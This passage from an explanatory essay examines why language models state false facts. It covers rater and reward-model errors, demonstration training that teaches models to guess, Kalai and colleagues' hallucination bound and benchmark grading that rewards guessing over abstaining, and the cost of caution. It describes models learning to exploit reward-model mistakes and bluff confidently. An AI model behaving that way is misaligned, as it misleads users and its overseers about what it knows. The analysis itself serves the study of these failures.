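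The experiment shows that a learned reward can fail even when every label is correct by the standard the researchers chose. It does not directly measure factual accuracy, because the gold model was itself trained on raters' preferences. Gao and colleagues note that in real training, raters sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want, a further source of error that the experiment left out.

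These two sources of error need different remedies. Developers can collect new comparisons during training, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, and use them to correct the reward model on the kinds of answers the chatbot has started to give. But new comparisons don't help with falsehoods that the same raters would miss again.

### Whether an imperfect reward still favours truth

The main objection is that an imperfect reward can still favour truth on average. Reinforcement learning cut InstructGPT's false answers about common myths by roughly 40 percent without an answer key. People also often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, which is one reason developers collect comparisons.

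There is theoretical support for this objection. Gao and colleagues considered a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent random noise. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected gain in true reward is a fixed share of the gain in the proxy:

share = Var(true reward) / ( Var(true reward) + Var(noise) )

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of the apparent gain is real. Further optimisation against such a proxy improves the answers less than it appears to, but it never makes them worse on average.

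A newer experiment by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supports this point. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons. In some runs they drew the labels at random, with the better answer more likely to win, and about a third of the labels came out reversed. The best achievable improvement still grew with the number of comparisons M, roughly in line with √(log M). This growth is slow, as going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40 percent. They have not yet tested the result with human preferences.

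Collecting more data tends to cancel out random errors, but not errors that many raters share. In the birthday example with a 30 percent catch rate, raters preferred a false date to "I don't know" 70 percent of the time. More comparisons from them would only make the estimate of the false date's reward more precise, and that reward would still be 0.85.

The same example shows where the objection is right. A true date earned a reward of 2.20, which was 1.35 more than a false one, even though raters missed most of the errors. A model that could produce either date would learn to give the true one. This may be why InstructGPT improved on common myths. But a model that never learned the date can only invent one or abstain, and inventing one earns the higher reward.

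The reward model might still learn something more general than its raters' judgements. In a talk for the research group FAR.AI, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike discussed the hope that models will generalise from tasks people can supervise well to tasks they can't. In the most extreme version, developers would collect a lot of feedback and "hope for the best". Leike was sceptical but wanted researchers to run the experiment. Generalisation could not supply a birthday that neither the language model nor the reward model had learned, but it might allow the reward model to detect signs of a guess and score it below an abstention.

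Defenders of this view need evidence that raters' mistakes are systematic to meet the objection. Raters would have to prefer false answers to honest abstentions, on the kinds of questions chatbots get wrong, often enough that poor guesses earn more reward on average than abstaining. The reward model would also have to apply that preference to answers no rater has seen. And the chatbot should make fewer errors if developers rewarded fact-checked accuracy instead of approval and left the rest of the training unchanged. If raters catch most falsehoods, or if fact-checked rewards don't reduce the error rate, the main cause must be something else.

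## The view that human-written answers teach models to claim what they do not know

Before raters compare its answers, a model learns how to reply to questions from answers that people wrote. Three writers traced false answers to this earlier stage, called demonstration training. They argued that even a true, carefully checked answer can train a model to state things it doesn't know, because the model learns to reproduce the answer without the knowledge behind it.

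Leo Gao made the argument in a 2021 post that OpenAI later linked to in its ChatGPT announcement. John Schulman made it again in his April 2023 Berkeley lecture. That same month, the language-processing researcher Yoav Goldberg explained it step by step in an essay, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023), and credited Schulman with the central point.

### Imitating someone with hidden knowledge

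Gao's version starts from an identity in probability theory:

P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h)

Here x is a reply, and h is something the demonstrator knew that does not appear in the prompt. P(h) is the probability the model gives to each thing the demonstrator might have known, and P(x | h) is the probability that someone who knew h would write x. The model is not given h, so it can only learn P(x). Drawing a reply from P(x) is equivalent to picking an h at random from P(h) and then writing what someone who knew h would write. Gao concluded that the model in effect guesses the missing information and then acts as confidently as if it had observed it.

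Suppose demonstrators always look up birthdays, and the model has no information about Kalai's. Its best prediction of a demonstrator's reply gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365, or about 0.27 percent. It gives "I don't know" a probability of zero, because no demonstrator would write that. When the model answers a user from this prediction, it states a random date in the same words as someone who looked it up, and the date is wrong 99.7 percent of the time.

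The problem remains if the demonstrators cannot find some of the answers. If they find nine birthdays in ten and write "I don't know" for the rest, the model learns to copy that rate and abstain on 10 percent of such questions, even if it knows none of the answers.

Gao's own example was a model that can ask its user questions. People rarely need to ask about common sense, so a model that imitates them will rarely ask either, even if its common sense is poor. The demonstrator may also have a skill that the model lacks. Someone good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, and a model that copies this habit won't use one even for sums it gets wrong.

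*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a model guesses and then becomes certain that its guess will succeed. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results. The model picks each box half the time, which is reasonable, since it has no information about where the prize is. But in the records a prize followed every choice, so once the model has picked a box it predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is still one half. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a stock trader with private information, where a model imitating the trader learns to expect a profit from any trade.

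The same mechanism could explain why chatbots build on their own mistakes. Once a model has written "10 September", the text resembles one by an author who knew the date, so the most likely continuation is one in which the date is correct. Ortega and colleagues showed that the error disappears if the model's own choices don't count as evidence about what the expert knew. That correction requires knowing which parts of the record depended on hidden information, and those parts aren't marked in ordinary text.

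In principle, developers could also put everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt. Gao thought this impractical, because people rely on so much unstated knowledge, and warned that if developers leave something out, the model guesses without indicating that it has.

Some tasks nearly meet the condition anyway. Goldberg divides requests into those based on a supplied text, those that rely on the model's own knowledge, and creative ones, and applies the argument only to the second kind. When someone asks for a summary of an article, the model and the demonstrator both have the article. InstructGPT's low rate of invented content after demonstration training, which a reader of the essay raised as a counterexample, comes from tasks of this kind. Web search should also narrow the gap between what the model and the demonstrator know, if the model can read the pages the demonstrator used.

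### What a hundred demonstrations teach

Schulman described a model's knowledge as a graph of linked facts. In this picture, as The Decoder reported, fine-tuning teaches the model a function that turns facts from the graph into replies. If the graph already contains the genre of *Star Wars*, a demonstration that answers "sci-fi" teaches the model to state facts from the graph. But when a demonstration gives *Solo* as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph has no such film, the model learns to produce a title even when the graph doesn't contain one.

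Suppose demonstrators answer 100 questions correctly, and the model knows 60 of the answers. It could reproduce those 60 by learning to state what it recalls, but learning to give a plausible answer of the right type, using memory where possible, would help with all 100.

The training penalty favours the second habit. Suppose that on each of the other 40 questions the model can narrow the answer down to 20 equally likely candidates. It guesses with probability g and otherwise abstains, so the demonstrator's answer has probability g/20. The penalty, as in any next-word training, is minus the logarithm of that probability:

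penalty = −log(g / 20) = 3.00 − log(g)

The penalty is 3.69 per question if the model guesses half the time and falls to 3.00 if it always guesses. The best value of g is 1 however many candidates there are, because every demonstration in the set contains an answer rather than an abstention. The calculation assumes that the model does not memorize the 40 new answers.

The mismatch also works in the other direction. Suppose the demonstrators write "I don't know" in reply to 20 further questions, and the model knows the answers to eight of them. Those eight examples train it to withhold facts it has. The full set of 120 questions then looks like this:

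| Demonstrator's reply | Model knows the fact | Model does not know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer | 60 examples of stating a known fact | 40 examples of guessing |
| Writes "I don't know" | 8 examples of needless refusal | 12 examples of admitting ignorance |

Even a model that could tell perfectly which facts it knew would learn the wrong behavior from this set of demonstrations. It knows the answers to 68 of the questions, but the human writers declined to answer eight of those, or 12 percent. It doesn't know the answers to the other 52, but the writers answered 40 of them, or 77 percent. A model that imitated the demonstrations well would reproduce both rates. The developers can count the 100 answers and the 20 abstentions, but they can't see how many of each involve facts the model knows.

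The model would guess more if the demonstrators had researched more thoroughly. If they had found all 120 answers, the set would contain no abstentions, and the model would learn to guess on every question outside its knowledge. Less thorough demonstrators would leave more abstentions in the set, some of them on facts the model knows. Demonstrations can also push a model towards saying less, as they did in InstructGPT's results on common misconceptions. The argument therefore predicts more guessing only in some cases, depending on what demonstrators do when they are unsure and how their knowledge compares with the model's.

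Gao considered needless caution less dangerous than claiming knowledge the model lacks, though it could lead people to underestimate what a model knows. A model whose demonstrators know more than it does about law but less about chemistry, for example, can learn to claim too much about law and too little about chemistry.

### Training on another model's answers

By 2023 developers were training small open models, such as Alpaca, on answers from OpenAI's much larger ones. In this setup the large model replaces the human demonstrator, and it usually knows more than the small one. Schulman predicted that the small models would learn to follow instructions but also hallucinate more. Goldberg made the same prediction and added that a small model might learn to abstain where the large one had abstained, even on facts the small one knew.

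A month later, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reported on models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters trained on ChatGPT's answers, most of them from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, stayed flat or fell as the researchers added more of this data. In one example, a model copied the layout and confident tone of ChatGPT's answer to a technical question but got the content completely wrong.

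This fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it. The researchers scored correct answers and did not separate errors from abstentions, so it is unclear whether the imitators guessed more often than before. They attribute the gap mainly to the small models having learned much less in pretraining. Narrower training worked much better. After training on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of Natural Questions, the imitators came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on the test. That training may have taught the models new facts or helped them retrieve facts they already had.

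A student model can also learn overconfidence from its teacher. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined students that did badly after learning from models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Hallucination was most common on factual questions, where more reasoning cannot supply a missing fact. In 16 attempts at a question, the right answer often appeared at least once but was not the most frequent answer, which suggests guessing. The paper attributes the problem to the teacher's training, which had rewarded confident answers. A student could learn this overconfidence even if it knew exactly as much as its teacher.

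In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of hidden knowledge by using one 7-billion-parameter model as both teacher and student, so that the two differed only in the information they were given. On a sample of 100 problems, the model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 180 times per answer when it worked unaided, and about nine times when it was given the solution. The researchers then trained each copy of the model on one of two sets of 800 correct answers. The model had written one set unaided and the other with the solutions provided.

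On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.8 percent. The copy trained on the unaided answers scored 51.0 percent, and the copy trained on the answers written with solutions in view scored 20.2 percent. The answers in the second set were correct, but training on them lowered the score because their author had seen solutions that the model would not have during the test. Those answers were also much shorter, about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) against 12,000, so some of the loss may come from learning to reason less. The test also concerned mathematics, where a model can recover from a doubtful step by checking it, but a model can't work out a forgotten birthday by reasoning for longer.

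*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a result that closely resembles Gao's identity. A student that can't see its teacher's extra context minimizes the usual imitation penalty by matching the average of the teacher's replies over every context the teacher might have had. Further training of the student can't remove the remaining error. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, uses the established name for the problem, the "imitation gap".

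### Why all three turned to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so its score depends on what it can produce from its own knowledge, and trainers do not need to know in advance what it knows. If it invents a title for the Han Solo film and the scorer marks the title wrong, the model becomes less likely to invent titles. Gao argued that a model that is consistently too confident or too cautious earns less reward and so has an incentive to become calibrated. Goldberg went further, arguing that questions that draw on the model's knowledge require this kind of training because "supervised training teaches the model to lie".

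The remedy assumes that the model has some internal sign of when it is guessing. In a 2022 interview on the podcast Talk RL, Schulman argued that a model's predictions of single words are generally well calibrated because next-word training rewards accurate probabilities. He inferred that models have the information they need to express uncertainty about whole statements, though they struggle at the edge of their knowledge. In the birthday example, a nearly even spread of probability over 365 dates is a sign that the model is guessing. A suitable reward could train the model to express that uncertainty in words, which imitation does not do.

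The model also has to abstain sometimes before any reward can encourage it. If a model writes 31,000 answers during reinforcement learning and abstains once in a thousand, the run contains about 31 abstentions. At once in a million, it will probably contain none. Goldberg therefore proposed starting with demonstrations that say "I don't know" in some cases. If these raised the rate to 5 percent, the run would contain about 1,550 abstentions to score. The demonstrators would still put many of them in the wrong places, but reinforcement learning could make abstention more common where it earned a good score and rarer elsewhere.

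All of this depends on a reward that tracks the truth. Goldberg expected made-up answers to score badly in the long run because they are likely to be wrong, but that happens only if the scorer can tell they are wrong. With raters who caught 30 percent of false dates, an invented birthday received 0.85 more reward than "I don't know". Reinforcement learning with that reward would strengthen the habit of inventing answers that demonstrations had started. Naboulsi's study of fake citations found a similar pattern, with the odds of a fabricated answer rising after demonstration training and again after preference training.

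Gao foresaw part of this difficulty in the 2021 post, warning that reward models encourage the model being trained to exploit their mistakes, and that imitation followed by reinforcement learning could have the problems of either method, both or neither. Gao also worried that the penalty for moving away from the demonstration-trained model discourages useful corrections to the model's confidence as much as any other change. At InstructGPT's settings, however, the penalty was too small for this to matter much.

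Goldberg's essay proposes a different scorer, a second model that would check whether the first model's answer meant the same as the demonstrator's. This would be a form of fact-checked reward, with demonstrations serving as an answer key rather than text to imitate. Correct answers would earn a very high score, abstentions a fairly low one and wrong answers a strongly negative one. Goldberg warns that these values are hard to set and that the model might learn to abstain too often. The key would also contain the demonstrators' gaps, so a correct answer from the model would count as a mismatch where a demonstrator had written "I don't know".

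### Whether training could add the missing fact

Some commenters on Goldberg's essay questioned the first step of the argument. In Schulman's picture, the graph of facts stays fixed while the model learns how to use it. But developers usually adjust weights throughout the network, so the training could add *Solo* to the graph, and the model would then know the title the next time someone asked. One commenter compared this with pretraining, where a model learns facts by predicting text and, the commenter assumed, does not learn to lie.

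The comparison with pretraining is weak, because a pretrained model also completes "Kalai's birthday is" with a date when it has never learned the right one. The rest of the objection is sound, and Goldberg anticipated it in his essay. When a demonstration contains a fact the model lacks, training can lower the penalty by making the model memorise that answer, or by making it more likely to give a film title whenever a question asks for one. Goldberg considered memorising harmless but of little use, since nobody can write a demonstration for every question. Developers want the model to generalise, but when it generalises from demonstrations of facts it doesn't know, it learns to make up answers.

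Goldberg wrote that the argument "provably holds", but the essay does not prove that a model will generalise from unfamiliar answers to claiming things it does not know. In the example of 100 demonstrations, the model might learn from the 60 familiar answers to reply directly, as developers want, and merely memorise the other 40. Experiments are needed to measure how much a model memorises unfamiliar answers and how much it generalises from them.

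Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, show that the answer depends partly on the training formula. They represented facts as tables of random digits, which a model can memorise but can't infer. A teacher model knew five tables that its student had never seen. The researchers compared two ways of measuring the gap between them:

forward KL = Σ_v P_T(v) log( P_T(v) / P_S(v) )

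reverse KL = Σ_v P_S(v) log( P_S(v) / P_T(v) )

Here v is a possible next token, and P_T(v) and P_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give it. Forward KL penalises the student heavily for giving a low probability to a token that the teacher gives a high one. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so a correct digit that the student almost never produces has little influence.

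With reverse KL, students correctly answered an average of 13 percent of single-step questions about the new tables. On longer problems, one student followed the step-by-step format perfectly but filled it with wrong numbers. Switching to forward KL raised accuracy from 11 to 54 percent for one model and from 33 to 94 percent for another. Demonstration training is forward KL with a teacher that puts all its probability on the word the demonstrator wrote, so these results support the readers' view that such training can add facts.

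However, the conditions favoured memorising. The five tables had 500 entries in total and each seven-step training problem used 28 of them, so the same entries appeared repeatedly. By contrast, a set of demonstrations might include a fact such as Kalai's birthday only once.

In the one model that Tang and Yang examined layer by layer, learning facts changed the final layers most. Restricting training to those layers would therefore not stop a model from learning new facts, even if Schulman had in mind only light fine-tuning of the last few layers, as the readers suggested.

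In a test with real facts, Tang and Yang fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model directly on 809 questions about recent information and their answers. Its accuracy on these questions rose from 11 percent to 85 percent, so it had memorised most of the answers. Tang and Yang did not test whether the model had also become more likely to guess on questions outside the set, which is the harm Goldberg predicted.

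## The view that guessing pays and caution costs correct answers

Goldberg warned that the right scores for correct answers, abstentions and errors are hard to choose. Kalai and colleagues offer a rule for setting them. They first explain why a pretrained model makes false statements, then argue that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing over abstaining.

The four researchers, three from OpenAI and one from Georgia Tech, released the paper as a preprint in September 2025. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*. The new title shifts the emphasis from the origin of the errors to the grading. The revision also adds experiments to work that Santosh Vempala, the Georgia Tech researcher, still called "entirely theoretical" in December 2025. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the notes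 that accompany the published code, the team gave four leading models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about when to abstain.

### Why error-free text still produces errors

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the overall distribution of its training text, which can lead to errors even if every statement in that text is true. The text includes many people's birthdays, for example, so a model that matches it will also state birthdays, including those of people whose birthdays it never saw. A model could avoid errors by always replying "I don't know" or by reciting sentences from the text, but neither habit would match the distribution.

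Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when it generates statements is at least about twice its error rate when it classifies statements as true or false. In the classification test, half the statements are true and half are plausible errors chosen at random, and a statement is classified as true if the model's probability for it is above a certain threshold. For birthdays that were not in its training data, the model can do no better than chance. It gets about half the test wrong, so nearly all the dates it generates for those people are false.

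The factor of two comes from the half-and-half mix in the test. In an article that Live Science republished from The Conversation, the AI researcher Wei Xing instead attributes it to mistakes that accumulate as a model predicts one word after another. But the proof covers any model fitted to the distribution of the text, whether or not it writes word by word.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the result takes this form, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

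err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here err is the probability that the pretrained model gives a false answer, and N is the number of training examples, each a question with a reply. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training text, divided by N. For a question c, |E_c| is the number of plausible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and min|E_c| is the smallest such number for any question. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration.

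If the text contains 100 million examples and the singleton rate is 20 percent, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third subtracts about one and a half. A model with δ = 0 must then answer falsely at least 18 percent of the time. With 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

The proof allows the model to memorise every fact it has seen only once. These facts matter because they can be used to estimate how many facts the text leaves out, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the examples in a large sample concern facts that appear only once, then about a fifth of new examples will concern facts that the sample missed, and the guaranteed errors come from those. Kalai and colleagues also describe a learner that memorises everything it sees. On anything else, it abstains as often as the text does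 and otherwise guesses evenly among the possible answers. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so no one could raise the bound by much.

The term δ determines which models the bound applies to. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it rates highly and the probability of those answers in the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because if the model gave those answers too much or too little probability overall, rescaling their probabilities would lower the training penalty. A model that always abstains has a large δ. If "I don't know" is the answer to 5 percent of such questions in the training text and the model gives it for all of them, δ is 0.95 and the bound falls below zero.

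Later training can therefore remove the errors if the model stops imitating how often the text states a fact. Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations are inevitable only in pretrained models, although Xing called them "mathematically inevitable". They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know". Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

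A model that stops inventing dates has to depart from the distribution of its training text, so it can lose some calibration even as it improves. This could apply to GPT-4, which lost calibration after RLHF, though its exam results showed almost no improvement.

Some errors have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one D. Other errors, such as common misconceptions, come from falsehoods in the training text.

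### Why right-or-wrong grading never favours abstention

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a random guess at someone's birthday therefore scores slightly better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. The same applies to a model with web search when the search doesn't settle the question.

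A penalty for errors changes this. Choose a confidence threshold t, and give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for an error. The average score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points, so answering at 80 percent confidence gains 0.2 points on average, while answering at 70 percent confidence loses 0.2. (The preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at a threshold of 0.9. Setting t to 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

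The penalty can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini under right-or-wrong grading. With a 3-point penalty for each error, o4-mini scores −201 per hundred questions because it makes many errors, while the newer model scores −56.

### Ten benchmarks and the open rubric

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Eight came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions. Nine of the ten used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

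The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a hallucinated answer. Language models also grade several of the other tests, and they sometimes accept a long wrong answer as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

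Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some have little to do with factual recall. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas. But developers advertise their models with these tests. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on several of the ten.

Researchers have already built tests that penalise hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more will help much. They contrast hallucination with a chatbot's habit of starting too many replies with "Certainly". A developer can fix that habit with one dedicated test, because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on other tests. But a model that learns to abstain loses points on nearly all of them. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored.

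They propose an open rubric, which means including the scoring rule in the question. For example, the prompt could include an instruction to answer only if more than 75 percent confident, because an error loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Some exams for people have used similar rules, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

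Stating the confidence threshold matters because no single threshold suits every use. If the penalty for wrong answers is unstated, a model tuned for a mild penalty will lose to a more cautious model when the penalty is severe, and the cautious model will lose when it is mild. If the penalty is stated, one model can do well whatever the penalty by adjusting how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the numbers of right and wrong answers. A model that guesses as often at a 90 percent threshold as at a 50 percent one would fail the check.

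When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025, it made a similar complaint, that marking without penalties for wrong answers encourages models and the labs that train them to attempt every question. The accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), says that such benchmarks reinforce overconfidence during later training. The new test subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and ignores abstentions, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50 percent. At launch, all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones.

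A model that guesses a lot can still come out ahead when each wrong answer loses 1 point. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88 percent, while Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43 percent correctly and had a rate of 58 percent. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Gemini therefore answered about 40 percent of all the questions wrong and Claude about 33 percent, for net scores of roughly 13 and 10. Gemini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 1.5 points, and Claude scores higher if it is above that. At a penalty of 1.5 points, answering is worthwhile only if the model is at least about 60 percent sure, so the ranking depends on how sure a user wants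 the model to be before it answers.

The two groups disagree about programming. Kalai and colleagues would add confidence thresholds to SWE-bench, where a faulty repair currently scores the same as an admission of uncertainty. Artificial Analysis argues that a model should never make up facts, but that trying something that might fail is useful in tasks such as writing code. The difference may depend on how easily an answer can be checked. A programmer can run a doubtful repair and discard it if it fails, but a reader who asks for Kalai's birthday can't test the answer as easily.

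### What caution costs a calibrated model

Even a model whose confidence exactly matches its accuracy will give fewer correct answers if it declines questions it is unsure about. Suppose such a model is asked 100 questions. It is 90 percent confident about 50 of them, 50 percent confident about 30 and 10 percent confident about 20. If it answers everything, it gets 45, 15 and 2 right in the three groups, or 62 in all, and the other 38 answers are wrong.

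If the model answers only when its confidence is above 75 percent, it attempts only the first group and gets 45 right and 5 wrong. It has avoided 33 errors and lost 17 correct answers. The best policy depends on the penalty:

| Questions the model answers | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Score with no penalty | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 62 | 38 | 0 | 62 | 24 | −52 |
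| Those with at least 50% confidence | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Those with more than 75% confidence | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 30 |

All 17 lost answers count as needless refusals, but better training in when to abstain could not have prevented them. Fifteen come from the group of questions on which the model is 50 percent confident, where it cannot distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. Keeping those 15 correct answers would mean accepting 15 errors.

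Whether the loss matters depends on how people use the answers. An answer with an even chance of being right is a useful lead for someone who will check it, but it could easily mislead someone who won't. A reader who considers an error three times as bad as a correct answer is good will prefer the cautious policy, despite the 17 missing answers.

A model loses fewer correct answers to caution when it knows more. If web search raised the middle group from 50 to 90 percent confidence, the model would get 74 questions right by answering everything. If it answered only when it was more than 75 percent confident, it would get 72 right and 8 wrong, so caution would lose two correct answers instead of 17.

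A less specific answer can also help. A model may have low confidence in the day of an event but fairly high confidence in the season. Answering "sometime in autumn" is then more useful than abstaining and less likely to be wrong than giving a date. Kalai and colleagues therefore define the ideal response as the most useful one that still meets the confidence threshold. Their scoring rule has only three categories, which are correct answers, errors and abstentions. They call this a "false trichotomy" because it leaves out how serious an error is and the many ways to express doubt.

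### When confidence is a poor guide

The loss of 17 assumes that the model sorts the questions correctly. A real model may be confident about facts it has wrong and doubtful about facts it has right, and it then loses more. Here are three models that would all get 62 right if they answered everything, and that all answer exactly 50 questions:

| How well confidence tracks being right | Right | Wrong | Correct answers lost |
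|---|---|---|---|
| It separates the three groups perfectly | 45 | 5 | 17 |
| It swaps ten questions from the 90% group with ten from the 50% group | 41 | 9 | 21 |
| It has no connection with being right | 31 | 19 | 31 |

Compared with the first model, the second loses four more correct answers and makes four more errors, while the third loses 14 more correct answers and makes 14 more errors. In principle, a better measure of confidence would prevent this extra loss, even if the models learned nothing new. Training that rewards well-placed abstentions aims to reduce this extra loss.

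To abstain selectively, a model needs higher confidence on the questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong, and calibration alone does not guarantee this. A model that answers 62 of 100 questions correctly and reports 62 percent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated. But at a threshold of 75 percent it would decline all 100 questions and lose the 62 correct answers, and at 50 percent it would answer all of them.

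Conversely, a model may sort the questions well but overstate its confidence throughout, reporting 80 percent where it should report 50. At a threshold of 75 percent, it would answer 80 questions and get 20 of them wrong. A developer can fix this by raising the threshold or adjusting the temperature, whereas no threshold will fix bad sorting.

Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration alongside accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues explain why calibration does not measure hallucination. A model that hallucinates on every question is still perfectly calibrated if it gives each wrong answer 0 percent confidence.

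OpenAI's 2022 complaint about caution covers both kinds of loss. A developer can't tell which kind it faces from the number of needless refusals alone. It would have to compare the model's refusals with those of an ideal model that has the same knowledge, or at least test whether the model usually gets the declined questions wrong.

### Whether users would leave

Xing's main objection is commercial. In the article that Live Science republished, Xing argued that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30 percent of queries, users accustomed to confident answers would probably abandon it. A *Science* news report, partly reposted in Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*, quotes Xing more bluntly: "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product." The report adds that some experts wonder how far OpenAI will go in putting truthfulness ahead of engagement.

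As evidence, Xing described an air-quality monitoring project in Salt Lake City. People engaged less with the system when it flagged uncertain measurements than when it displayed confident ones, even if those later proved inaccurate. The comparison is suggestive, but Xing gave no figures, and someone checking air quality has less at stake than someone asking about a drug dose.

The 30 percent figure is even weaker. Xing called it a conservative estimate based on Kalai and colleagues' analysis, but their preprint doesn't estimate how often a finished chatbot would abstain. The closest number in it comes from a hypothetical example in which 20 percent of birthdays appear once in the training text. Users also ask chatbots for rewritten emails, summaries and computer code, and missing facts are less often an obstacle in those tasks.

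Search reduces abstentions further. In Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, the researcher Erik Velldal attributes recent improvements mainly to models' growing use of internet searches and other tools. In the example of 100 questions, if search raised the cautious model's confidence on the middle group to 90 percent, the model would abstain on 20 questions instead of 50.

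Xing was also concerned about the cost of computing. To estimate its confidence, a system may have to generate and compare several possible answers, which is expensive for a service with millions of queries a day. Xing thought the expense worthwhile in medicine, finance and supply chains, where errors cost more than computing does. Kalai and colleagues note that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. This only partly answers Xing, whose concern is the cost of each query, but a model that had learned during training when to abstain would not need to generate several answers each time.

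Varying the confidence required for an answer by context, as Vempala suggested doing, would also reduce the conflict. A chatbot could guess freely in a pub quiz but require 90 percent confidence for a medical question. OpenAI says that errors are worse than abstentions, and in its published guidance for its models it prefers expressing uncertainty to giving confident information that may be wrong.

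Developers have since built models that rarely guess on hard factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision of the test, gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 4 percent at its best setting, the lowest of any model. When it doesn't have the right answer, it nearly always declines or gives only part of an answer, whereas the earlier Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with a rate of 88 percent, nearly always gave a wrong one. The revision removed some easier questions, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

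A model can have a low hallucination rate without a good score, because it can decline most of the questions it can't answer, however many there are. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has one of the lowest rates, at 8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67, with 79 percent of its answers correct. Those figures imply that about 12 percent of its answers were wrong, which is more than half of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The leading models therefore differ in how they trade off answering against declining, and under the test's 1-point penalty, the model that can answer more questions correctly scores higher even though it also guesses more.

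These results show that a company can build a cautious model without giving up on the mass market. Showing that users prefer one would take evidence of how they react to refusals. An interviewee in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) made a broader version of Xing's complaint, saying that developers optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. New scoring rules for benchmarks would change little if customers themselves reward guessing, but the open rubric could make a large difference if customers would accept more abstentions and developers avoid them only because of leaderboards.

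### How far the argument applies to rewards from raters

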